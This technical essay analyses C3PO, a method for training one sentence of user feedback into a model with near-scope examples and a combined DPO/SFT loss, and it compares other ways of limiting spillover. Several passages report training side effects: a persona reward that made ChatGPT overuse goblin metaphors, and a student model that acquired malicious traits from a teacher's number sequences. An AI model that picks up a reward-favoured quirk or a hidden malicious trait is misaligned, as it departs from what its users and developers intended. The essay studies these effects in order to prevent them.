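The near-scope prompts about the landlord and the piano teacher involve emails, but not work emails. The one about the handbook concerns work but doesn't involve an email. An out-of-scope prompt from the random collection might ask for the area of a circle.

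For the prompt about Priya, the model's usual answer might be:

> Dear Priya, I hope your week is going well. I am writing to follow up on the £480 invoice from Halden Print. Could you please let me know whether you have had a chance to pay it? They have asked for an answer by Friday. Thank you very much for your help, and please get in touch if you need anything further from me. Kind regards, Sam

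The model then sees this answer together with the feedback and revises it:

> Hi Priya, have you paid Halden Print's £480 invoice? They want an answer by Friday. Thanks, Sam

The short email becomes the better answer in the pair, and the long one becomes the worse. The email to the landlord has no revision, so the only target is the polite, full-length message the model already wrote.

The model has to learn by comparing examples that brevity applies only to work emails. In the data, its emails about invoices get shorter, but those about boilers don't.

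### Prompts in the wrong group

GPT-4 can put a prompt in the wrong group. The template for near-scope prompts includes an example of this error, in which the domain to avoid is the quality of Airbus aircraft and the category is plane crashes. One draft prompt asks for a fictional news article about an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem, which is plainly in scope. The revised list changes the aircraft to a Boeing. Stephan and colleagues included the mistake and its correction to show GPT-4 how to check its own work. They don't report how many such mistakes remained in the data they used after this check.

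Suppose the near-scope prompts for "keep my work emails short" mistakenly include "Email the facilities manager to complain about the heating". The model is then trained to keep its original long email for that prompt while shortening other work emails. It may learn to keep complaints long, or to shorten all work emails a little less. If the test prompts contain the same mistake, a long complaint will be scored as correct.

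The opposite mistake directly trains the model to overgeneralize. If GPT-4 lists the email to the landlord as in scope, the model learns from a preference pair that a private email should be short. With enough such pairs, the model would shorten private emails even if the training worked perfectly.

The random prompts can also be wrong for a particular piece of feedback, and Stephan and colleagues describe no step for checking this. One piece of feedback in their tests was an instruction not to answer questions about calculus. If the mathematics problems among the random prompts include calculus, the data will contain ordinary answers to questions the user wanted the model to refuse.

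### Errors in the answers

The revised email to Priya is shorter, but it also begins "Hi" instead of "Dear" and no longer offers further help. The user asked for neither change. An accidental difference matters little if it appears in only one of hundreds of pairs. But if most revisions become more casual as they become shorter, the model will learn to write casual emails as well as short ones.

C3PO's revision template makes such extra changes more likely because it calls for "an amazing high-quality response that incorporates the feedback", which can lead the model to improve other things at the same time. The template also includes an instruction to keep everything important from the old answer, which should protect details such as the Friday deadline. Near-scope examples limit where the requested change applies, not what it consists of, so they don't correct these extra changes.

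The feedback also doesn't specify how large the change should be. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes synthetic pairs for the concept "short", generated by GPT-4o-mini with targets of under 50 words for the better answer and 400 to 450 for the worse one. That gap makes length the most obvious difference in every pair, but a model trained this way on work emails might keep every message under 50 words, even one that needs 120.

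A revision can also fail to follow the feedback at all. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the model criticizing an answer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, especially in smaller models. C3PO uses one model, with about 7 billion parameters, for both roles. If its revision of a work email is still long, training on the pair teaches the model little about length and instead reinforces whatever else differs between the two answers.

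López-Ávila and colleagues measured how often a similar step failed. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt and used a separate classifier to check that it had. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts, about 20% of the pool, had no acceptable refusal. Discarding them would have left gaps in the data, possibly at the hardest prompts. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. Stephan and colleagues describe no comparable check on their revisions. A program could check compliance with "keep my work emails short" by counting words, but feedback about tone would need a second model as judge.

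C3PO's use of the model's own earlier answers for prompts outside the scope looks like a good choice. López-Ávila and colleagues first used harmless examples with answers from another data set, then replaced those answers with ones that Qwen wrote and a classifier checked. Wrongful refusals on XSTest fell from 15% to 5% with one set of refusal data and from 25% to 4% with another. Both the source of the answers and the checking changed at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

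*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) gives reason to avoid marking the boundary in supervised fine-tuning with a bad example, such as a clipped email to the landlord under the heading "do not write like this". When training text contained a warning such as "do not use" followed by insecure code, models learned to produce the code despite the warning. C3PO avoids this problem because its near-scope examples contain only the answer the model should give.

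### Boundaries that the generator misses

GPT-4 may never generate some kinds of request. Suppose a user asks the model to summarize a contract and draft a covering email to the client. Only the email should be short. If no training prompt combines an email with another task, the data contain no evidence about how long the summary should be. The test prompts come from the same categories and the same generator, so they are unlikely to reveal the problem.

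Both of C3PO's templates for writing prompts exclude doubtful requests, such as an email to a former colleague about a holiday. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also leaves the model with few examples close to the boundary, where they are most useful. López-Ávila and colleagues instead had their generator vary the strength of the cases and include borderline ones, which gives the model more information about where the boundary lies, provided that the labels on those cases are right.

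The researchers also tested on pairs made from an older set of prompts with different subtopics. This test is somewhat harder than C3PO's, which splits the prompts within each category at random. However, the same generator wrote both the training and test pairs, and they had not fully checked for near-duplicates between the two sets.

Other recent methods look for the missing cases more systematically. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful requests. For each type of harm, its developers list the words that also appear in legitimate requests and the legitimate uses closest to that harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire science education. The generator then uses this list to write safe examples. For feedback about work emails, the shared words might be "deadline" and "meeting",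 and the closest cases that the feedback doesn't cover might be job applications and messages to a sports club's committee. A person could read such a list in a minute and add what was missing before GPT-4 wrote hundreds of prompts.

Facts have more obvious neighbours than style preferences. In a template from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 receives a changed fact about a subject, supplies an unrelated fact about the same subject, and writes a question whose answer should stay the same. For example, changing a basketball player into a soccer player should not change his nationality. A generator can go through a person's birthplace, nationality and profession one by one, but it has no ready-made list for a preference for short work emails, where neighbours could differ in recipient, purpose, format or language.

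Observed mistakes are another source of boundary cases. *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair* (2026) writes rules to correct a model's recurring errors and uses some of the model's other failures as examples of when a rule should not apply. It then tests each rule on separate examples and rejects it if the harm outweighs the benefit. It doesn't train the rules into the weights, but a developer could collect data for C3PO in a similar way. For instance, any private email that came out too short after a first round of training could supply a near-scope prompt for the next round. Real mistakes reveal boundary cases that GPT-4 didn't generate, but users are exposed to the mistakes first, and someone has to notice them.

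### Training without examples of where to stop

Some recent methods that turn text into weights use no near-scope examples. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) converts a written description of a skill into a LoRA adapter. To generate the training inputs, a model is prompted only for inputs that would naturally trigger the skill. During training, each input comes with a short name for the skill. This name indicates that the skill is wanted, so there is less need to infer this from the request.

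In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a hypernetwork, a model that produces weights for another model, to turn written feedback directly into a LoRA adapter, without generating data for each new piece of feedback. The training examples come from successful attempts at tasks such as household chores in a simulator, and each example pairs a set of instructions and feedback with the task they were used for. The training therefore includes no cases in which the feedback is irrelevant. This does limited harm while each adapter is used only for the current task and is replaced after a failed attempt. It could matter more when they merge adapters into a lasting one for use on new tasks.

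C3PO's way of writing near-scope prompts doesn't work for the feedback "be more concise with this user", because the same prompt can be in scope when one user sends it and near-scope when another does. Training on both would give the model two conflicting targets for the same prompt.

A cue in the prompt removes the conflict. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, the researchers teach a model a new word, "~short", by adding "Give me a ~short answer" to each training prompt. For comparison, they train a LoRA adapter on the same pairs without the added sentence, so nothing in that adapter's prompts marks when a short answer is wanted. A service could add such a word to one customer's requests and also train on the same questions without it, using the model's usual answers as targets. The near-scope prompts would then be easy to write,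 but the service would have to keep a small part of the feedback in every prompt from that customer.

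## The case for training it in: a loss that changes some answers and holds others still

Near-scope examples affect a model only through the training loss. C3PO's loss has to make the model shorten work emails while keeping an email to a landlord at its old length, even though the same weights produce both. DPO on the in-scope pairs can shorten the work emails, but it compares the new model with the old one only on those pairs, not on the email to the landlord.

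### Why DPO doesn't protect other prompts

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from an older objective for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. The penalty on drift, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is averaged only over prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only work emails, the model's birthday letters can change completely without increasing the penalty.

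This can cause harm because a neural network doesn't store its answers to each prompt separately. An update that shortens the email to Priya can also shorten the one to the landlord.

A DPO update pushes the two answers in a pair apart with a weight of $\beta$ times a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the model ranks the pair more confidently. With $\beta = 0.1$, each pair starts with a weight of 0.05. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the update doesn't depend on what is happening to other prompts.

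Preference pairs don't compare one prompt with another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the best model under the objective. Pairs of work emails can show that a short one is preferred to a long one, but they contain no information about private emails.

Raising $\beta$ to limit spillover ties the model more closely to its old answers on work emails, which are the ones the user wants to change. When Stephan and colleagues tried values above 0.1, the only effect they found was that the model followed the feedback less on in-scope prompts.

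### The C3PO loss

C3PO uses DPO for the in-scope pairs and adds two SFT terms for the other prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(I)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(O)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(N)$$

Here $I$ contains the in-scope pairs, while $O$ and $N$ contain the out-of-scope and near-scope prompts, with the old model's answers as targets. For the request to email the landlord, the loss falls when the new model gives the old full-length email a higher probability. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much keeping old answers counts relative to learning new ones.

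A developer could instead write near-scope preference pairs that mark the full-length email to the landlord as better than a clipped one. But the DPO loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, so such pairs could make private emails longer than they used to be. SFT on the old model's own answers trains the model to reproduce the old behaviour.

At the start of training, the SFT terms have almost no effect on average. The old model already fits its own answers as well as any model can. Each sampled answer pushes the weights a little, but over many faithful samples the pushes cancel:

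$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]_{\theta=\theta_0}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}=0$$

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of the sum is zero. Once DPO has changed the weights and private emails start to get shorter, the old full-length emails become less probable, and the SFT terms begin to pull the model back.

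A small $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily make this pull weak. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, a near-scope answer has a weight of 0.1, twice the starting weight of an in-scope pair. As the model learns the in-scope pairs, their weight shrinks, while the near-scope weight stays the same.

These figures assume that the SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, as the formula implies. Some training programs average them instead, which would make the pull from a 200-token answer 200 times weaker. A developer who copies $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ into another program should check whether it sums or averages.

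The SFT terms directly cover only the prompts in the training data, which has at most 768 near-scope prompts for each piece of feedback after C3PO sets aside a fifth for testing. If none of them asks for an email to a dentist, that email stays at full length only if the model generalizes from similar prompts. C3PO therefore relies on the same tendency to generalize that causes spillover, but adds examples so that the model also generalizes about when to leave its answers unchanged.

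### What DPO aims for on work emails

The target of the SFT terms is the old model. Stephan and colleagues derive the target of the DPO term from how C3PO makes its pairs. In every pair, the better answer is the old model's revision and the worse one is its usual answer. They call these pairs two-policy preference data, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy that revises answers and $\pi^-$ the policy that gives the usual ones.

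Suppose someone shuffles the two answers in a pair, labels them $a$ and $b$, and hides which was better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ came from the revising policy is

$$p(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{\pi^+(a\mid x)\,\pi^-(b\mid x)}{\pi^+(a\mid x)\,\pi^-(b\mid x)+\pi^+(b\mid x)\,\pi^-(a\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the revising policy wrote $a$ and the ordinary policy wrote $b$. The denominator adds the probability of the reverse. Dividing everything by the numerator gives

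$$p(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(a\mid x)}{\pi^-(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^+(b\mid x)}{\pi^-(b\mid x)}\right)$$

This matches the Bradley–Terry model, the model of preferences behind DPO. It gives each answer a score and computes the probability that one answer wins by applying the logistic function $\sigma$ to the difference between the scores. The score, or implied reward, is therefore

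$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}$$

up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. An answer has a high reward if the revising policy is much more likely to produce it than the ordinary policy is. A well-written email that both policies are equally likely to produce has a reward of zero.

For any reward, the model that maximizes the objective behind DPO is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. C3PO's reference model is the old model, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi^-$. Substituting the implied reward gives

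$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi^-(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}=\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An invented example with only two possible answers, a long email and a short one, shows what this means.

| | Long email | Short email |
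|---|---|---|
| Old model, $\pi^-$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Revising model, $\pi^+$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Implied reward | −1.50 | 2.08 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 2$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The old model's odds of writing a short email are 1 to 9, and the revising model's are 4 to 1, which is 36 times as high. At the optimum, the odds are the old odds times $36^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 2$ the factor is 6, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 0.40.

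At $\beta = 1$, the DPO optimum matches the revising model. SFT on the revised answers has the same target, so in theory DPO goes further than SFT only when $\beta$ is below 1.

C3PO uses $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the factor $36^{10}$, so a model at the optimum would write a long email about once in 400 trillion attempts. Stephan and colleagues describe values of $\beta$ below 1 as sharpening the revising model's distribution while penalizing answers the old model was likely to give. This can be useful because the revising model in the example still writes a long email one time in five.

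However, the same exponent amplifies every difference between the two policies, including accidental ones. Suppose the old model opens 30% of work emails with "Hi" and the revising model opens 60% with it, regardless of what else the email contains. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained to the optimum would open all but about one in 118,000 work emails with "Hi", although the user asked only for shorter emails.

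### Why real training need not reach that optimum

Stephan and colleagues train for one epoch, so the model sees each example only once and may stop well short of the DPO optimum. The SFT terms and the limited size of the LoRA adapter also limit how much it can change. The calculation for $\beta = 0.1$ therefore shows the direction in which DPO pushes the model, but it doesn't predict how C3PO's emails turn out.

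The researchers checked their formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million preference pairs. The reward they fitted to the pairs matched the predicted one, and $\beta = 1$ reproduced $\pi^+$, as derived. C3PO has at most 768 in-scope pairs for each piece of feedback, and each pair has a different prompt.

In the two-answer example, with independent draws, a short email beats a long one in 72% of pairs and a long email beats a short one in 2%. In the other 26%, both emails are the same length. The ratio of 36 to 1 is 72% divided by 2%, so the finite optimum depends on the rare pairs in which the long email wins.

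C3PO's data contain only one pair of emails per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible emails, so the same two emails are unlikely ever to appear in the opposite order. Without such reversals, the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. The length of training and the other constraints therefore determine where the model stops, rather than the optimum in the formula.

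The derivation also assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, but C3PO produces each better answer by revising the worse one. Suppose the reviser shortens seven out of every nine long emails and leaves every short email short. It still produces 80% short emails and 20% long ones, as in the table, but no pair has a long email as the better answer and a short one as the worse. Even at $\beta = 1$, DPO would then train the model toward writing short emails every time instead of 80% of the time.

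### Choosing the weights

Stephan and colleagues tuned C3PO on ten pieces of human-written feedback from the same collection they used for their final scores, so the settings may suit that collection slightly better than new feedback. The table gives the settings they chose and what happened when they changed them.

| Setting | Value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$, weight on out-of-scope answers | 0.2 | Little effect as long as it stays above zero |
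| $\lambda_2$, weight on near-scope answers | Above zero | Above 0.1, the model follows the feedback much less, with only slightly less spillover |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | At 0.05, the model follows the feedback less and overgeneralizes more; at 0.15 and 0.25, it only follows the feedback less |
| LoRA rank | 64 | A lower rank reduces adherence to the feedback; a higher one makes answers worse generally |
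| Learning rate | 0.00005 | Below 0.00001, the model never follows the feedback well enough, even after several epochs |
| Epochs | 1 | More epochs change little and sometimes increase spillover |

The LoRA rank is the width of the two thin matrices in the adapter, so a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The learning rate sets the size of each update.

Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ had to be above zero, so neither random out-of-scope prompts nor close neighbours could replace the other. This supports the argument that the two have different effects.

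The sensitivity to $\lambda_2$ probably arises because near-scope and in-scope prompts overlap. An email to the landlord and an email to Priya use much of the same wording, so keeping one long tends to keep the other long too. A question about the area of a circle has little in common with either, which may be why $\lambda_1$ matters less. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a milder form of this conflict when they added harmless counterparts to their refusal data and the model then refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

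A developer therefore can't eliminate spillover simply by giving near-scope examples more weight, because beyond some point the extra weight mostly prevents the model from learning the feedback. C3PO still achieved the best combined score of the methods the researchers compared, but its balance between learning the feedback and limiting spillover is sensitive to tuning.

The result for $\beta = 0.05$ is harder to explain. By the two-policy formula, the optimum for the email example would almost always be short at both 0.05 and 0.1. Halving $\beta$ also halves the starting weight of each pair relative to the SFT terms, which could explain why the model followed the feedback less. But that should also reduce spillover, and the researchers observed more. A smaller $\beta$ also lets DPO keep pushing the two probabilities apart for longer, so the model may have drifted further in ways that didn't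 help it follow the feedback.

A service that uses C3PO can't repeat this search for each user, because each user provides only one sentence of feedback and no test examples. It has to pick one set of weights for all feedback, whether users ask it to shorten work emails or to avoid answering questions about calculus. The best weights probably vary between requests and may also differ for models newer than Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the researchers tuned.

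### Matching the old model's full probabilities

Each SFT term uses one sampled answer per prompt. Stephan and colleagues also tried replacing SFT with knowledge distillation, which uses more information about the old model. At every token of the sampled answer, the new model had to match the old model's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

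Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the old model's answer $y$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose the old model's email to the landlord begins "Dear", but it would sometimes have written "Hello". SFT raises only the probability of "Dear", while distillation also preserves the smaller probability of "Hello".

The researchers expected the extra information to help, since similar methods have helped networks retain old skills while learning new ones. Instead, distillation made the model follow the feedback substantially less well on in-scope prompts. They describe distillation as a stronger constraint and suggest that allowing subtle changes on out-of-scope prompts may help.

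That explanation is incomplete, according to an analysis that goes beyond their paper. If the old model's answers are faithful samples from its own probabilities, the SFT loss on a prompt has the expected value

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the old model's answers are, and training the new model can't change it. Minimizing the SFT loss is therefore the same, on average, as minimizing the divergence from the old model. The divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so distillation has the same target. Apart from the division by $T$, the two losses have the same average gradient, but distillation estimates it with less noise.

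But C3PO's samples do not faithfully reflect the old model's distribution of answers. Stephan and colleagues sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.7. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling then keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 70% of the probability.

Suppose the old model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next words. With these settings, it writes the first word about 67% of the time, the second about 33%, and the third never. SFT on the samples trains the new model towards those frequencies, while distillation trains it towards the original probabilities.

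The SFT terms in C3PO therefore push the model towards more predictable answers from the start of training, rather than preserving its original behaviour exactly. Users who generate answers at the same temperature and top-p might barely notice, because those settings already favour likely words.

This difference in targets makes the two constraints unequal, but it doesn't explain why the model follows the feedback more closely with SFT than with distillation. Making the next word more predictable on questions about history has no obvious connection with shortening work emails. Perhaps the noise in single samples weakens the SFT constraint in practice. Dividing by $T$ could also have changed the strength of distillation relative to DPO, in which case different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ might have restored the lost adherence.

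An experiment could separate these explanations by sampling several old answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, and tuning the weights separately for SFT and distillation. If distillation still reduced adherence, the cause would be something other than the sampling settings or the weights. The existing comparison is good evidence for preferring SFT in C3PO as Stephan and colleagues built it, but weaker evidence against distillation in general.

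### Limiting drift in one direction

Corridor regularization limits only one kind of change, whereas SFT and distillation are both meant to preserve everything about the old answers to selected prompts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* for a problem in which a model acquires a trait that is never mentioned in its training data. For example, a teacher model prompted to prefer owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, trained on those numbers without the prompt, may start to prefer owls too.

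To measure this drift, the researchers use fixed questions with fixed candidate answers, some of which express the trait. Before training, they record how the answers' log-probabilities differ between neutral system prompts and ones with the trait. They use these differences to compute a direction, a set of weights that combine the log-probabilities into one number that rises as the model moves towards the trait. The direction describes changes in the model's output probabilities, not in its internal activations.

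During training, they calculate how far this number has moved from its starting value. If $\delta$ is the change, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\Big[\max(0,\delta-\tau)^2+\max(0,-\tau-\delta)^2\Big]$$

The penalty is zero while $\delta$ stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the corridor that gives the method its name. The researchers set the corridor's width from the variation between questions in the original model, so that small fluctuations are not penalized.

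In one test, a prompt made the teacher malicious, and the researchers measured how often the second model gave malicious answers after training on the numbers. Both models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers compared the corridor with a KL penalty, which limits divergence from the original model more generally.

| Training method | Malicious answers | Change in accuracy on the number task, in percentage points |
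|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 29.55% | – |
| Corridor regularization | 6.45% | 0.0 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.29% | −0.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 1.5 | 13.58% | −6.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% | −12.3 |

The strongest KL penalty reduced malicious answers more than the corridor did, but it also lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The corridor's 6.45% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 5.25 points, so its true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller.

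The corridor lowered accuracy in some tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the rate at which the model named owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the number task fell by 4.3 points. Across the five animals the researchers tried with Llama, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

It is also unclear how much the exact direction matters. In a separate set of Qwen runs, the corridor reduced the owl preference from 15.4% under ordinary SFT to 2.0%. A corridor along an unrelated direction left it at 13.0%, which suggests that restricting drift along an arbitrary direction does little. But when Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels before computing the direction, the rate still fell to 2.6%. Holding answers to related questions steady may have been enough, even without correctly identifying which answers expressed the trait. If so, the fixed questions worked somewhat like C3PO's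 near-scope examples.

User feedback poses a harder problem because the same change is wanted in some answers and unwanted in others. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to learn about numbers and never to become malicious, so they could restrict malice on every prompt. But a user who asks for short work emails wants brevity only in those emails, and restricting brevity on every prompt would prevent the model from following the feedback.

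Liu and colleagues list unknown traits as an open problem for their method, since a developer can restrict only a trait that someone has thought to measure. This is less of a problem with verbal feedback, because a user who says "Keep my work emails short" has already named the trait most likely to spread.

A developer could adapt the idea by measuring drift only on near-scope prompts. For a private email with a long answer $y_L$ and a short answer $y_S$, a suitable measure would be

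$$m(x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_S\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_S\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_L\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_L\mid x)}$$

This quantity is positive if training has made the short answer more probable relative to the long one. DPO increases it on work emails, where the short answer is better. The combined loss would therefore increase it on in-scope prompts and hold it near zero on near-scope ones. Neither Stephan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this combination, and the corridor experiments used SFT instead of DPO.

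Such a corridor would leave the model freer to learn the feedback than SFT on complete near-scope answers does. But it would not penalize accidental changes, such as replacing "Dear" with "Hi" in private emails. If it restricted only the average of $m(x)$, emails to landlords could become shorter while letters to grandparents became longer, without penalty. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict $m(x)$ separately for each prompt, or at least each category of prompt.

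## The case that spillover is what training does by default

Corridor regularization and the C3PO loss both need an extra term to stop a change from spreading. This may be because models learn a broad change more easily than a conditional one, which would make spillover the default result. If so, examples of private emails that should stay long have to counteract this tendency throughout training, and the change will spread to any cases the examples don't cover.

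### Why a broad change can be cheaper

A hypothetical model with four weights shows how spillover could happen. The first weight applies to every request, the second to emails, the third to anything about work, and the fourth only to work emails. The model shortens an answer by the sum of the weights that apply, and the user wants that sum to be 1 for work emails.

| | All four weights at 0.25 | Only the fourth weight, at 1 |
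|---|---|---|
| Shortening of a work email | 1 | 1 |
| Shortening of a private email | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortening of a work report | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortening of an answer about vaccines | 0.25 | 0 |
| Size of the change to the weights | 0.5 | 1 |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Both solutions fit the work emails perfectly, but the broad one needs a change only half as large. Training that starts from zero and uses only work emails will reach the broad solution, because each work email activates all four weights and each step raises them equally.

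Adding the other three kinds of request, with a target of 0, makes the narrow solution the only perfect fit. The boundary examples therefore work, but training has to move the weights twice as far. If training stops early, or a penalty on large changes limits it, private emails will still come out somewhat short.

The amount of spillover depends heavily on how strongly the model represents the condition. If a work email activated the fourth weight three times as strongly as the others, training on work emails alone would shorten private emails only a sixth as much as work emails. A user who types one sentence of feedback cannot know whether the model represents the intended distinction that strongly.

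### How goblins spread from one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of spillover in widely used products. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that began by describing a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that suited this personality, but the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures too.

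The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which makes those mentions about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

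The prompt's request for playful language explained part of the difference. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

This still didn't explain the goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI tracked creature words during training both with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

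Goblins can increase by the same proportion everywhere and still be far more common under Nerdy. If training doubles the odds of a goblin on every prompt, a rate of 10% becomes about 18%, while a rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.2%. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt is. OpenAI's observation is therefore what we would expect if training had given the model a general push toward goblins, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

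A second process reinforced the habit. OpenAI used answers generated during reinforcement learning as targets for SFT, and some of these answers mentioned goblins. Training on them made the model mention goblins more often in later answers. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions turned out to be legitimate.

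OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction not to mention goblins, though users could remove that instruction with a command.

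The Nerdy reward differs from a single user's sentence of feedback because it was a learned reward for a persona, applied across many training tasks. OpenAI never asked for goblins, so the case most resembles an accidental side effect of feedback, such as work emails that begin with "Hi" after a user asks for shorter ones. The account includes no comparison run without the reward. OpenAI also reused the answers as training data, so some of the spread may have come from later training rather than the original reward.

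### The same habit in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit under conditions they could vary. They sampled 10,000 ordinary requests, told Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to include a goblin in each answer, and kept the answers that complied. They then trained separate copies of two models on these answers, each copy with a different system prompt, and counted mentions of goblins when each copy was given its training prompt and when it was given others.

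The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 60.1% and 50.5%.

By contrast, training under more distinctive prompts produced little spillover. Averaged over three of them, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. One distinctive prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and after training under it, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common with that prompt than with the others. A single round of SFT under a Nerdy prompt therefore doesn't reproduce the spread that OpenAI saw.

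Goblins did spread beyond the three distinctive prompts when training included an earlier round. In that round, the researchers trained on goblin answers with no system prompt, which put goblins in 46.4% of answers outside the distinctive prompts. A second round under the distinctive prompts raised this to 68.0%, although that round had almost no effect outside those prompts when used alone. OpenAI's models also went through many rounds of training, some on earlier answers with goblins, so this history may explain much of the spread in those models.

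Zhao and colleagues explain spillover by proposing that a model has a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes this shared persona. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the less the learned behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. These averages cover four behaviours, including concise reasoning in mathematics, and the strength of the correlation varied between them.

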